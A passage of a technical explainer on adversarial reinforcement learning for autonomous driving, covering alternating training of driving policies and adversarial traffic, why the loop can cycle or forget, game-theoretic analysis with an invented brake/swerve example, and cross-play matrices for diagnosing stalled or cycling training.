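# Cycling and forgetting when a driving policy and adversarial traffic are trained in turn

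## The training loop and the three ways it fails

Adversarial training aims to make a learned driver more robust by training it in simulation against opponents that also learn. The learned driver, called the *driving policy*, is usually a neural network that takes in the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and outputs steering, throttle and braking, or a short planned path. The opponent, called the *adversary*, is a second learned policy or trajectory generator that controls other vehicles and earns reward when the driving policy does badly. Researchers turned to this method because crashes are rare, so a policy trained only in *ordinary traffic* (recorded or simulated vehicles not trained to cause failures) meets dangerous situations too rarely to learn from them.

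The driving policy and the adversary normally learn in turn. If the adversary were fixed, the driving policy could memorize its behavior, so the adversary has to keep learning too. But then each side faces a changing opponent, and both can keep improving against each other for a long time without making the car any safer.

### One round

Start with a driving policy that already copes with ordinary traffic. One *round* of training then has four steps:

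1. Freeze the driving policy, so that its weights stop changing.
2. Run many simulated episodes and train the adversary by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) until the driving policy's score falls.
3. Freeze the adversary.
4. Run many more episodes against it and train the driving policy until its score recovers.

The next round gives the adversary a new driving policy to attack.

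Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, used about the simplest traffic scene in which this can happen, with one car following another on a highway. They update both sides at the same time, but the scene works just as well for taking turns. The driving policy controls the rear car and observes its own speed, its speed relative to the front car, and the time headway, which is the gap in metres divided by its own speed. It outputs one number between −1 and 1, negative to brake and positive to accelerate. The adversary observes the same three quantities plus the rear car's acceleration, and it chooses the front car's acceleration. Its reward at each moment is 1 divided by the headway, capped at 100, so it earns 0.5 for a two-second headway and 2 for a half-second headway.

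With more lanes, the adversary can also cut in. Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a single round on a simulated highway. Each learning car observes the positions and velocities of five nearby vehicles and picks one of five actions: change lane left, change lane right, speed up, slow down, or carry on. The driving policy earns 0.5 for accelerating or holding top speed and 0.3 for staying in the right lane, and loses 1 for a collision. The adversary earns 1 if only the driving policy's car crashes, earns 0.5 if both crash, and loses 1 if it crashes alone. Over 100 test runs among these adversaries, the policy trained against them collected more reward and lasted longer, on average, than the policy trained in rule-based traffic. Because the policy was tested against the same adversaries it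 had trained on, the result is little evidence of how it would perform against an adversary that can respond to it.

### Why the adversary has limits

Without limits on the front car, the adversary would soon learn the trivial solution of stopping dead. Kuutti and colleagues kept the front car's acceleration between −6 and 2 m/s² so that the car behind could always avoid a crash. They also kept the front car's speed between 12 and 30 m/s, the range in which earlier tests had produced the most collisions.

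An example shows how the limits keep a crash avoidable. Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s with a two-second headway, so 60 m apart, when the front car brakes at 6 m/s² until it reaches the 12 m/s floor. A follower that reacts one second late and then brakes equally hard loses 18 m of the gap and has 42 m left. If the front car instead stopped on the spot, the same follower would need 30 m before braking and another 75 m to stop, so it would crash even if it reacted instantly.

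*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a scenario as solvable if at least one possible policy can get a return above a chosen safety threshold in it. In an unsolvable scenario, every action leads to the same large penalty, so the policy can't learn from the reward which action was better. Mei and colleagues argue that the policy then becomes over-cautious instead of learning to avoid accidents.

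### The objective

The loop is an attempt to solve this problem:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\psi\in\Psi}\ J(\theta,\psi),\qquad J(\theta,\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi_\theta,\,\psi)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here

- $\theta$ stands for the weights of the driving policy $\pi_\theta$, and $\psi$ for the weights of the adversary;
- $\Psi$ is the set of permitted adversaries, which is where the acceleration limit goes;
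- $\tau$ is one episode, the sequence of states and actions that results when the two sides meet;
- $s_t$ is the state of the traffic at time step $t$, $a_t$ is the driving policy's action, and $r(s_t,a_t)$ is its reward, which typically adds up progress and subtracts penalties for collisions and leaving the road;
- $T$ is the last time step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less;
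- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes, so $J$ is the driving policy's expected return.

The inner minimum finds the permitted adversary against which a given driving policy performs worst. The outer maximum finds the driving policy with the best worst-case performance.

In game theory, a *best response* is the policy that does best against a fixed opponent. In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so here the adversary's return would be $-J$. Not every driving set-up is zero-sum. In the highway example above, a crash between the two cars lowers the driving policy's return by 1 and raises the adversary's by 0.5. A *mixture* picks one of several policies at random for each episode. An *equilibrium* is a pair of policies or mixtures from which neither side gains by changing alone. The only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is a pair of mixtures in which both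 players choose each move a third of the time.

In every finite zero-sum game, taking the max or the min first gives the same value if both sides may use mixtures of policies. If each side must commit to a single policy, the side that chooses second can have an advantage, and the training loop always has a side that chose second.

In fact the loop does not solve the max-min problem directly. Written out, round $k$ does this:

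$$\psi_{k+1}\approx\arg\min_{\psi\in\Psi}J(\theta_k,\psi),\qquad \theta_{k+1}\approx\arg\max_{\theta}J(\theta,\psi_{k+1})$$

The objective scores each driving policy against its own worst adversary, but the update on the right scores them all against one adversary, which was a best response to the *previous* driving policy. A new driving policy can therefore score very well in the update and still do terribly against its own worst adversary.

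### Where the loop comes from

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the alternating procedure for simulated robots. They wanted control policies that would still work when moved from a simulator to the real world, so they treated everything the simulator gets wrong as an extra force on the robot. A learned adversary applies that force, for example to the foot of a one-legged hopper. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. On four of the five tasks, the adversarially trained policies had a higher average reward than policies from the same learning algorithm without an adversary, even in tests with no disturbance. The fifth task, balancing a pendulum, was too easy to show a difference.

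Pinto and colleagues train the robot first and the adversary second, the reverse of the round above. Over a long run, the order mainly affects the final result. If the driving policy trains last, it has learned to handle the final adversary, and its last training score comes from an opponent that has had no chance to adapt to it. Pinto and colleagues chose not to compute an equilibrium at each iteration, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of available actions. They instead repeat the two phases until convergence, which may not happen.

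The early driving work took over different parts of this. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, kept the whole loop but had no other vehicles. A single car keeps or changes lanes on an empty three-lane road, and the adversary disturbs the car's own acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum. They saw three things go wrong when the game was zero-sum:

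- The driving policy became too conservative.
- It failed early in training and never climbed out of a region of poor performance.
- The adversary applied the maximum disturbance all the time, and the driving policy overfitted to that.

They tried to fix this by giving the adversary a bonus for keeping its disturbances below the maximum strength. Early on, when any disturbance upsets a weak policy, the adversary does best with mild ones, and it moves to stronger ones as the policy improves. Even so, most of their adversarially trained policies were less efficient and less safe than the ordinary baseline. The exception combined the bonus with training against an average of the opponent's past behaviour.

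*Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019) has real traffic interactions but only the adversary's half of the loop, because the car under attack follows fixed rules and never retrains. Wachi gives each adversarial vehicle a personal reward for keeping to the road and arriving quickly, on top of the reward for making the other car fail. This is a second way of keeping attacks sensible, through the adversary's reward instead of hard limits on its motion. With one adversarial vehicle in a 3D driving simulator, a pure attacker made the rule-based car fail in 98.0% of 1,000 episodes, but the attacker failed just as often because it rammed its target. Wachi's full method caused failures in 78.1% of episodes, while the adversary failed in only 2.8%. In one of the failures it caused, the rule-based car hits a rock and the adversary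 touches nothing.

In 2026 work, the adversary is often a pretrained traffic model fine-tuned to produce trajectories that lower the driving policy's return. ADV-0, from *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), repeats the round many times, with the adversary going first. AWM, from *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026), stops after one round.

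### Non-stationarity

*Non-stationarity* is the change in a learner's environment caused by the other side's learning. In the example of the two cars on the highway, suppose the adversary of round three brakes often but gently. The driving policy's learning algorithm keeps a value estimate, a prediction of the return from each state onwards. For the state "25 m/s, two-second headway, front car steady", the prediction is high because nothing bad has ever followed. In round four the adversary learns to hold a steady speed and then brake at the full 6 m/s². The driving policy's value estimate for that same state is now too high, and any stored episodes it still learns from show the front car's old behaviour.

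Freezing one side limits the damage because the estimates, though wrong at the start of each phase, can catch up if the phase is long enough. When both sides update at once, the estimates don't get that time, and Nie and colleagues give the resulting instability as a reason for freezing their adversary before the planner trains.

*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weak adversary produces few failures to learn from, while a weak driving policy fails in nearly every episode, which is also uninformative. Long phases can make this worse because they give one side time to get far ahead of the other.

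### Forgetting

*Forgetting* is the loss of a skill because training no longer includes the situations that need it. Suppose the adversaries in the first few rounds brake hard in front of the car, and by round ten they all cut in from the next lane. A single policy could handle both by keeping two seconds of headway and braking promptly for anything that shortens it. But thousands of episodes pass without a car braking hard in front, and the updates that improve the response to cut-ins also change the weights that used to produce prompt braking. When a hard-braking car appears again, the policy brakes too late.

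Training against an adversary can also make a policy worse at ordinary driving. In Kuutti and colleagues' car-following scene, purely competitive training left the rear car either too cautious or so closely fitted to the adversary that it forgot how to drive in non-adversarial traffic. Both faults worsen ordinary driving, but the overcautious policy may not have lost any skill. It may hang far back because it has learned that the car in front is usually trying to cause a crash.

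Nothing about the game forces forgetting. The all-round policy exists, and more varied training data could in principle keep the old skill alive.

### Cycling

*Cycling* is a return to earlier strategies because each best response opens a weakness that an earlier opponent exploited. Suppose the driving policy mainly chooses how much room to leave in front. A short gap prevents other cars from cutting in, but leaves little distance to stop if the car in front brakes hard. A long gap leaves plenty of stopping distance, but a car in the next lane can cut in and slow down. Suppose also that no gap in between is safe against both attacks.

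The driving policy starts with a short gap. The adversary learns to brake hard, so the driving policy switches to a long gap. The adversary then learns to cut in, and the driving policy goes back to the short gap. Each phase succeeds by its own measure. Better optimisation would not help, because both sides already find exact best responses. Better memory would not help either, because even if the driving policy remembers how to handle hard braking, it gets no reward for doing so when step 4 of the current round contains no hard braking.

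The loop can cycle even when every attack is solvable. Mei and colleagues' condition requires only that each scenario be solvable by some policy, which can differ between scenarios. Here the long gap solves hard braking and the short gap solves cut-ins. The driving policy could choose its gap at random for each episode, so that neither attack works every time, but the plain loop has no step that would produce such a mixture.

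How often real traffic has this structure is an empirical question. A moderate gap and quick braking may well deal with both attacks, in which case the driving policy can settle on that behavior. In all three failures that Ma and colleagues saw on their empty road, training got stuck rather than cycling.

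## Why alternating best responses can cycle

Training a driving policy and an adversary in turn doesn't guarantee that they converge. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), which trains a car to turn left at a junction in the SUMO traffic simulator, argues that alternation keeps the driving policy from overfitting to one fixed attack and so lets it converge toward a robust policy. But even in a game with two choices on each side, alternating best responses can cycle instead.

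### Two manoeuvres, two attacks

The numbers in this example are invented. A car comes up on an obstacle in its lane and can either brake or swerve into the next lane. The adversary controls one other vehicle. It can tailgate, in which case it will probably run into the back of a car that brakes, or it can drive alongside and block the next lane. The collision rates are:

| | Adversary tailgates | Adversary blocks |
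| --- | --- | --- |
| Car brakes | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Car swerves | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The game is zero-sum, and the collision rate is the adversary's payoff. For now, each side must fix its strategy before observing the other's.

Start with a driving policy that always brakes, and let every phase of training find the exact best response.

1. Tailgating causes collisions at a rate of 0.6 and blocking at 0.1, so the adversary learns to tailgate. The log shows 0.6.
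2. Against a tailgater, swerving cuts the rate from 0.6 to 0.1, so the driving policy learns to swerve. The log shows 0.1.
3. Against a car that swerves, blocking raises the rate from 0.1 to 0.8, so the adversary learns to block. The log shows 0.8.
4. Against a blocker, braking cuts the rate from 0.8 to 0.1, so the driving policy learns to brake. The log shows 0.1.

After two rounds the car always brakes, as it did at the start. The logged collision rate runs 0.6, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and repeats until training stops. Every adversary phase raises the rate and every driving phase returns it to 0.1, so each phase looks like successful learning. But the log doesn't include the finished driving policy's collision rate against the best attack on it, which is the number that matters. That rate is 0.8 if training stops after an odd number of rounds and 0.6 after an even number.

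### The equilibrium

Suppose the driving policy brakes with probability $p$ and swerves otherwise. Its collision rate is then

$$0.6p+0.1(1-p)=0.1+0.5p \quad\text{against a tailgater,}$$

$$0.1p+0.8(1-p)=0.8-0.7p \quad\text{against a blocker.}$$

Braking more often raises the rate against tailgating and lowers the rate against blocking. The larger of the two rates is smallest when both are equal, at $p=7/12$, where each is $47/120$, or about 0.39. The table is symmetric, so the same calculation for the adversary gives tailgating with probability 7/12. These two mixtures are the equilibrium.

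A car that brakes seven times in twelve therefore has a worst case of 0.39, compared with 0.6 for always braking and 0.8 for always swerving. The adversary can do no better than 0.39 even if it knows the mixture exactly.

The training loop never picks this mixture, because against an adversary that always tailgates, the mixture gives 0.39 and always swerving gives a better 0.1. Starting at the equilibrium doesn't help much either. Both attacks work equally well against the 7/12 mixture, so the adversary may shift to always tailgating, and the driving policy then switches to always swerving in its next training phase.

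Exact best responses can miss even a single manoeuvre with a better worst case than the mixture. Suppose the car can also slow down gently from further back, which gives a collision rate of 0.3 against either attack and needs no randomness. Swerving has a collision rate of 0.1 against a tailgater, and braking has the same rate against a blocker, so the driving policy never picks the gentle slowdown and training cycles as before. A moderate following gap that copes fairly well with both hard braking and cut-ins has the same problem. The loop can settle on a compromise only if the compromise does as well against each attack as the specialised response does.

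An adversary that mixes its attacks can stop the cycle without making the driving policy robust. The ideal adversary in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* mixes by taking the distribution of realistic traffic and multiplying each trajectory's probability by $\exp(-J/\tau)$, where $J$ is the driving policy's return and $\tau$ sets how strongly the attacks concentrate on the worst cases. Suppose this adversary plays the brake/swerve game, with both attacks equally common in ordinary traffic and $J$ equal to minus the collision rate. At $\tau=0.1$ it tailgates a braking car 99% of the time, and the cycle continues. At $\tau=2$ it tailgates only 56% of the time, which is below 7/12, so braking is still the car's best response and the cycle stops. The car then always brakes, with a training collision rate of 0.38 and a worst case of 0.6.

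### Who sees whose move

By training against a frozen driving policy, the adversary learns how often the car brakes, but not what it will do in the current episode. The adversary can find out in a modified game where it starts behind and to one side of the car, watches the car's first movement, and then either closes up or pulls alongside.

Suppose the adversary sees the car's manoeuvre before responding. If the car brakes, the adversary tailgates and the collision rate is 0.6. If the car swerves, the adversary blocks and the rate is 0.8. The driving policy's best choice is therefore to brake, and it has no reason to switch, so the cycle disappears. Randomising no longer helps, because the adversary responds to whichever manoeuvre the car makes.

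If the car instead acts second, after seeing where the adversary is, it swerves when the adversary is tailgating and brakes when the adversary is blocking from the side. The collision rate is then 0.1 whatever the adversary does.

| Who sees the other's move in time | Best driving policy | Collision rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversary | Always brake | 0.6 |
| Neither | Brake with probability 7/12 | 0.39 |
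| Driving policy | Swerve from a tailgater, brake beside a blocker | 0.1 |

So the same four collision rates give a sixfold difference in outcome, and only one of the three versions needs a mixture.

A reactive adversary needs two skills, one for each manoeuvre, but it practises only against the manoeuvre that the current driving policy uses. In the first round the car always brakes, so the adversary learns to close up on a braking car and learns nothing about swerving ones. If it stays behind a car that swerves, the driving policy will switch to swerving, and the adversary will then learn to block. If it still remembers how to close up on a braking car, the driving policy goes back to braking and stays there. If it has forgotten, braking carries a low penalty again and the cycle restarts, this time because the adversary forgot.

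### Fixed trajectories and reactive traffic

Driving researchers make this choice of move order whenever they decide how the adversarial vehicle moves, often for reasons of computing cost. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, use an adversary that commits in advance. They take 500 recorded traffic scenes and pick one vehicle in each as the attacker. Each time a scene comes up in training, the algorithm does the following:

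- A motion-prediction model proposes a set of plausible future trajectories for the attacker, each with a probability.
- The algorithm compares every proposal with the driving policy's last few recorded drives through the same scene and estimates how likely a collision is, giving earlier collisions more weight.
- It multiplies the two numbers and keeps the trajectory with the highest product.
- The simulator replays that trajectory while the driving policy drives and learns.

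The attacker chooses its path based on how the car drove last time, then follows that path whatever the car does during the episode. Zhang and colleagues' derivation depends on this, since it assumes that the car reacts to the traffic but not the other way around.

In the brake/swerve game, such an attacker can't switch from tailgating to blocking when it sees a swerve. If the car can see in time that the next lane is occupied, it effectively moves second, and one policy with two responses reduces the collision rate to 0.1. There is then no reason to cycle, although the policy can still forget one of its responses. If the attack becomes visible only after the car has committed to a manoeuvre, the original game still applies, and the attacker's choice will follow the driving policy as it changes between braking and swerving. The attacker will lag behind because its choice depends on several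 stored drives instead of only the latest one.

A test can have the same structure. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) evaluates a driving model by running each scene twice. In the first run, the surrounding vehicles replay a recording while the platform records the car's path. Before the second run, the platform picks an adversarial trajectory that is plausible, smooth and likely to hit that path. In the brake/swerve game, a car that always brakes would meet a tailgater in the second run and crash at a rate of 0.6. A car using the 7/12 mixture would crash at a rate of 0.39, whichever manoeuvre the first run recorded. Because the adversarial trajectory is chosen against the model's previous drive, the test is harder on predictable models than on variable ones.

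Nie and colleagues use a reactive adversary. At every time step, each vehicle chooses its next short movement based on the current traffic, so an attacker can respond to a swerve one step after it starts. Real traffic is somewhere between this and a replayed path, because human drivers do respond to a swerving car, but after a delay and usually to avoid it.

A car trained only against replayed attackers may learn to swerve into a gap that a live driver would have closed. If the adversary instead has very fast reactions, the car may learn to stop swerving and accept the 0.6, even though no real driver could have blocked the swerve in time.

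### Training the car to anticipate the reply

Move order can also enter through the learning rule. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Stackelberg Driver Model for Continual Policy Improvement in Scenario-Based Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving*, treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and a follower plays the best response to that commitment. The driving policy is the leader and the surrounding vehicles are the followers. With $L_D$ for the loss of the driving policy, $L_A$ for the loss of the adversary, and $\theta$ and $\psi$ for their weights as before, the driving policy follows

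$$\nabla_\theta L_D-\nabla_\theta\nabla_\psi L_A\left[\nabla_\psi^2 L_A\right]^{-1}\nabla_\psi L_D .$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient, which treats the adversary as fixed. The rest estimates how the adversary's best response would shift if the driving policy changed a little, and how much that shift would hurt the car's performance. A leader that looks ahead like this expects the adversary to block if it swerves, so it doesn't switch to swerving just because the current adversary tailgates.

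The correction requires the adversary's loss to be curved. In the plain brake/swerve game, the collision rate changes linearly with the probability of tailgating, so the second derivative is zero and the inverse in the formula doesn't exist. The losses in Niu and colleagues include a term that rewards randomness in each policy, which can add some curvature.

They tested the result on a simulated three-lane highway with six vehicles. Driving among SUMO's rule-based vehicles, the leader policy collided in 15.7% of runs, while a policy trained with the surrounding vehicles as leader collided in 80.3%. Two more conventional versions of adversarial training, one with both sides moving at once and one with plain turn-taking, had collision rates of 57.0% and 61.5%. A policy trained without an adversary had the lowest rate, 12.4%, though it had the advantage of training in the same traffic as the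 test.

The gap between leading and following is large, but the comparison isn't quite matched, because the leader version also penalized the adversary for excessive aggression and updated the driving policy five times as often as the adversary. Niu and colleagues tried the leader version without the penalty (16.1%) and with equal updates (17.9%), but they didn't make both changes at once.

There is also little reason to blame the bad results on cycling. In the simultaneous and turn-taking versions, the adversarial vehicles crashed into each other in more than 93% of episodes when tested against the driving policy they had trained with. The driving policy therefore probably met few completed attacks it could learn from, and a 60% collision rate in ordinary traffic could mean that it forgot how to drive there. For the leader version, there is mild evidence against cycling. Niu and colleagues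 saved driving policies and adversaries at several points in training and tested them against each other. Against a given driving policy, adversaries with more training caused more collisions, whereas in the brake/swerve cycle an older adversary would often be more dangerous.

### Small steps instead of best responses

Unlike the brake/swerve example, real training never jumps from always braking to always swerving. Gradient methods change each policy a little at a time, so one might hope that the two policies would converge to the equilibrium.

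To check, let $x$ be the car's braking probability minus 7/12, and $y$ the adversary's tailgating probability minus 7/12. The collision rate is then exactly

$$\frac{47}{120}+1.2\,xy .$$

Apart from the constants, this is the function $f(x,y)=xy$, which theorists use as the simplest test case for learning in zero-sum games. The car takes steps that lower $f$ and the adversary takes steps that raise it. The equilibrium is at $x=y=0$.

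If both sides take a step of size $h$ at the same moment, the update is $x_{t+1}=x_t-hy_t$ and $y_{t+1}=y_t+hx_t$. Square both and add them, and the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+h^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

Every step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1+h^2$. A smaller step slows the escape and never reverses it.

If the sides take turns, the adversary responds to the car's *new* position, so $y_{t+1}=y_t+hx_{t+1}$. The quantity $x^2+y^2-hxy$ then stays constant. To see this, use the update rules to rewrite its value before and after a round:

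$$\text{before: } y_t^2+x_t(x_t-hy_t)=y_t^2+x_tx_{t+1},$$

$$\text{after: } x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}(y_{t+1}-hx_{t+1})=x_{t+1}^2+y_ty_{t+1}.$$

The difference is $x_{t+1}(x_{t+1}-x_t)+y_t(y_{t+1}-y_t)$, which is $-hx_{t+1}y_t+hy_tx_{t+1}=0$, so the quantity stays constant. For $h$ below 2, the points where it has a given value form an ellipse around the equilibrium, and play keeps moving around that ellipse forever.

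With the unrealistically large step $h=1$ and a start at $(1,0)$, the positions come out as whole numbers:

| Round | Taking turns | Both at once | Squared distance, both at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 4 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (−2, 2) | 8 |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (−4, 0) | 16 |
| 5 | (0, −1) | (−4, −4) | 32 |
| 6 | (1, 0) | (0, −8) | 64 |

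Alternating updates return to their starting point after six rounds. At a more reasonable $h=0.1$, a cycle takes about 63 steps, and simultaneous updates increase the distance by about 37% per cycle.

Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, proved this difference between the two schedules for all games in which the payoff is linear in each side's choice. They also showed that the turn-taking version converges with negative momentum. Ordinary momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, while negative momentum subtracts a fraction, which damps the rotation. It doesn't make simultaneous updates converge.

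The conservation law comes from Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, who prove it for any number of dimensions and for step sizes that differ between the two sides. They also prove that a learner that takes gradient steps in turn with its opponent has bounded regret, whatever the opponent does. *Regret*, the usual measure of success in this theory, is the difference between what the best single fixed strategy would have earned and what the learner did earn. Because total regret is bounded, average regret goes to zero even when the learner is cycling, so anyone monitoring a run can't detect cycling from average regret alone.

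Small steps act more like exact best responses as each phase gets longer. In this game, the slope the car follows depends only on $y$, which is frozen during the car's phase. A phase of 20 steps with $h=0.1$ is therefore the same as one step with $h=2$, and with a step that large the ellipse no longer closes. With longer phases, the probabilities reach 0 and 1, and the loop jumps between always braking and always swerving, as in the original example.

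### The general result

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows that the cycling in the brake/swerve game is typical of a large class of games and learning rules. Each player in the paper's model keeps a running total of what every action would have earned so far. It then plays the mixture of actions that maximises the expected total minus a penalty, called a regulariser, which typically keeps it from putting all its probability on the action with the highest total. One choice of penalty gives a version of gradient ascent, and another gives the replicator equation that biologists use to model natural selection.

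They prove that play is *recurrent*: from almost every starting point, it comes back arbitrarily close to where it started, infinitely many times. The conditions are these:

- The game is zero-sum, with two players and a finite list of actions for each.
- It has an equilibrium in which both players use every action with positive probability, as in the brake/swerve game.
- Learning runs in continuous time, as if the steps were infinitely small.

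The two players can use different penalties. The result also holds if the adversary's gain is a fixed positive multiple of the car's loss, plus or minus a constant, rather than exactly equal to it.

The proof uses two properties of the learning process. First, learning preserves volume when each point is described by how far ahead each action is in the running totals. A small cloud of starting points can stretch and bend, but it can't shrink to a point as it would if play converged. Second, a measure of distance from the equilibrium stays constant, much like $x^2+y^2-hxy$ above, so the cloud can't escape to infinity. Henri Poincaré showed in 1890 that a flow with both properties must keep returning close to almost every starting point.

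If no equilibrium uses every action, then under a slightly stronger condition on the penalty, the players gradually drop the actions that no equilibrium uses and then cycle among the rest. If the game has only one equilibrium and neither side mixes in it, each side is left with a single action and play converges. Mertikopoulos and colleagues call that condition fairly restrictive.

The gentle-slowing manoeuvre falls under this second result. It has a collision rate of 0.3 against both attacks and is the car's only action in any equilibrium, so in this model the car's probability of slowing gently goes to one. A car that plays exact best responses never tries it. Gradual learning works better here than full optimisation in each phase, because a learner that keeps running totals has faced both attacks and can favour a manoeuvre that does fairly well against either. Averaging over past play,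 as in fictitious self-play, benefits from the same effect.

Cycling can also occur with more than two players. The recurrence result extends to networks in which each connected pair plays its own zero-sum game and each player's payoff is the sum of its results in those games. This covers a car facing several adversaries only if their effects add up. It doesn't cover two vehicles that box the car in together, because neither could do it alone.

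Real training is also noisy, since both sides estimate their gradients from a limited number of episodes. In *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) add random shocks to the continuous-time version of the $xy$ game, and play no longer stays on its orbit. Its squared distance from the equilibrium grows steadily on average, and the expected time to get closer to it than the starting point is infinite. They contrast this with $f=x^2/2-y^2/2$, where each side's best position doesn't depend on the other's, and the same noise only makes play fluctuate around the equilibrium.

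*The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) proves that in games with finitely many actions, under random shocks of any size, each player comes arbitrarily close to using a single action all the time and keeps returning to some such state. Play can settle only at an equilibrium in which no player mixes actions. The brake/swerve game has no such equilibrium, so noisy learners would keep moving and would repeatedly come close to always braking or always swerving, the two policies that exact best responses alternate between.

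In all of these results, learning adjusts the probabilities of the actions or some other simple quantity, whereas training a driving policy adjusts the weights of a neural network. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Flokas and Piliouras, 2019) studies games with this extra layer, where each side controls the inputs of a smooth function whose output is that side's strategy in a simple zero-sum game. Cycles occur in these games too, and training can also settle at a spurious equilibrium, a pair of policies that doesn't solve the max-min problem.

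## Telling cycling, forgetting and a stalled adversary apart

The training log records how each side does against its current opponent, but almost nothing about how it does against earlier ones. Round $k$ adds two useful collision rates, one for the old driving policy $D_{k-1}$ against the new adversary $A_k$ at the end of the adversary's phase, and one for $D_k$ against $A_k$ at the end of the driving phase. Twenty saved driving policies and twenty saved adversaries make 400 possible pairings, and the log covers 39 of them.

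A log that alternates between 30% and 5% is therefore ambiguous, because the car may be improving every round or may be relearning the same two manoeuvres over and over. A log that settles at 5% is also ambiguous, because the adversary may have stopped learning.

### The cross-play matrix

A *cross-play matrix* is a table of results for every saved driving policy against every saved adversary. Building one takes four steps:

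1. Save a checkpoint of both sides at the end of every round.
2. Run every driving checkpoint against every adversary checkpoint with all learning switched off. Use the same scenes and random seeds for each pairing, which removes some of the noise from comparisons.
3. Run every driving checkpoint in ordinary traffic as well. Kuutti and colleagues cite a finding by Gleave and colleagues that policies fine-tuned against adversaries forget how to perform against normal opponents.
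4. Record how each episode ended and how far the car got. A low collision rate can also come from a car that barely moves, or from adversaries that crash into each other first, as they did in Niu and colleagues' experiments.

Some adversaries, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' CAT, choose a trajectory before the episode starts. For these, it makes sense to save the trajectories. An old trajectory may miss a newer car simply because the car is no longer where it used to be, so surviving it is weaker evidence than surviving an old adversary that can react.

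The four matrices below are invented. Each entry is a collision rate in percent, with driving policies in the rows and adversaries in the columns. The log contains only the diagonal entries and the cell immediately to the right of each.

Steady progress looks like this:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | Ordinary traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D1 | 5 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 2 |
| D2 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 40 | 2 |
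| D3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 2 |
| D4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The crash rate never rises down any column, so no later policy is worse than an earlier one against any adversary. The high rates at the top right mean that the adversary is improving too. D1 crashes 45% of the time against A4, but the log gave its rate under attack as 30% because that attack came from A2, which was still fairly weak. The low crash rates in D4's row were measured before any adversary had trained against D4.

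In the next run, the car loses its skill against old adversaries:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | Ordinary traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D1 | 5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| D2 | 12 | 5 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| D3 | 20 | 12 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| D4 | 28 | 20 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

The driving policy crashes more often against adversaries it trained against longer ago. Its ordinary driving also gets worse in this case, though a policy can forget old attacks without getting worse at ordinary driving.

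A periodic return gives a checkerboard:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | Ordinary traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D1 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 30 | 2 |
| D2 | 30 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 2 |
| D3 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 30 | 2 |
| D4 | 30 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 2 |

D1 copes with A3, an adversary from two rounds later, which would be surprising if the adversary were steadily improving. The brake/swerve game produces the same checkerboard. A cycle that takes more than two rounds produces diagonal stripes instead. If the cycle is longer than the run, the matrix may cover only the part of the cycle where old skills disappear, and it will then look like the forgetting matrix.

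All three runs have exactly the same log: 5, 30, 5, 30, 5, 30, 5.

In the last run, the adversary stops learning after round two:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | Ordinary traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D1 | 5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| D2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| D3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| D4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The last three columns of the log (5, 30, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5) are identical, so two rounds of adversary training changed nothing, even though the log looks like success. *Quantitative Representation of Scenario Difficulty for Autonomous Driving* (2024) treats a levelled-off return as a sign that an adversary has reached the best policy its algorithm can find. In an alternating run, the adversary's return may also level off because almost every attack fails and it has nothing to learn from.

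Alternatively, D2 may be robust, with nothing left for the adversary to find. The matrix can't show which is true because it contains only adversaries from the same run. The direct check is to train a new adversary from scratch against the frozen D4, as in Kuutti and colleagues' ARC. If the new adversary's collision rate is far above 5%, the original adversary had stalled.

### Training one policy on all the saved adversaries

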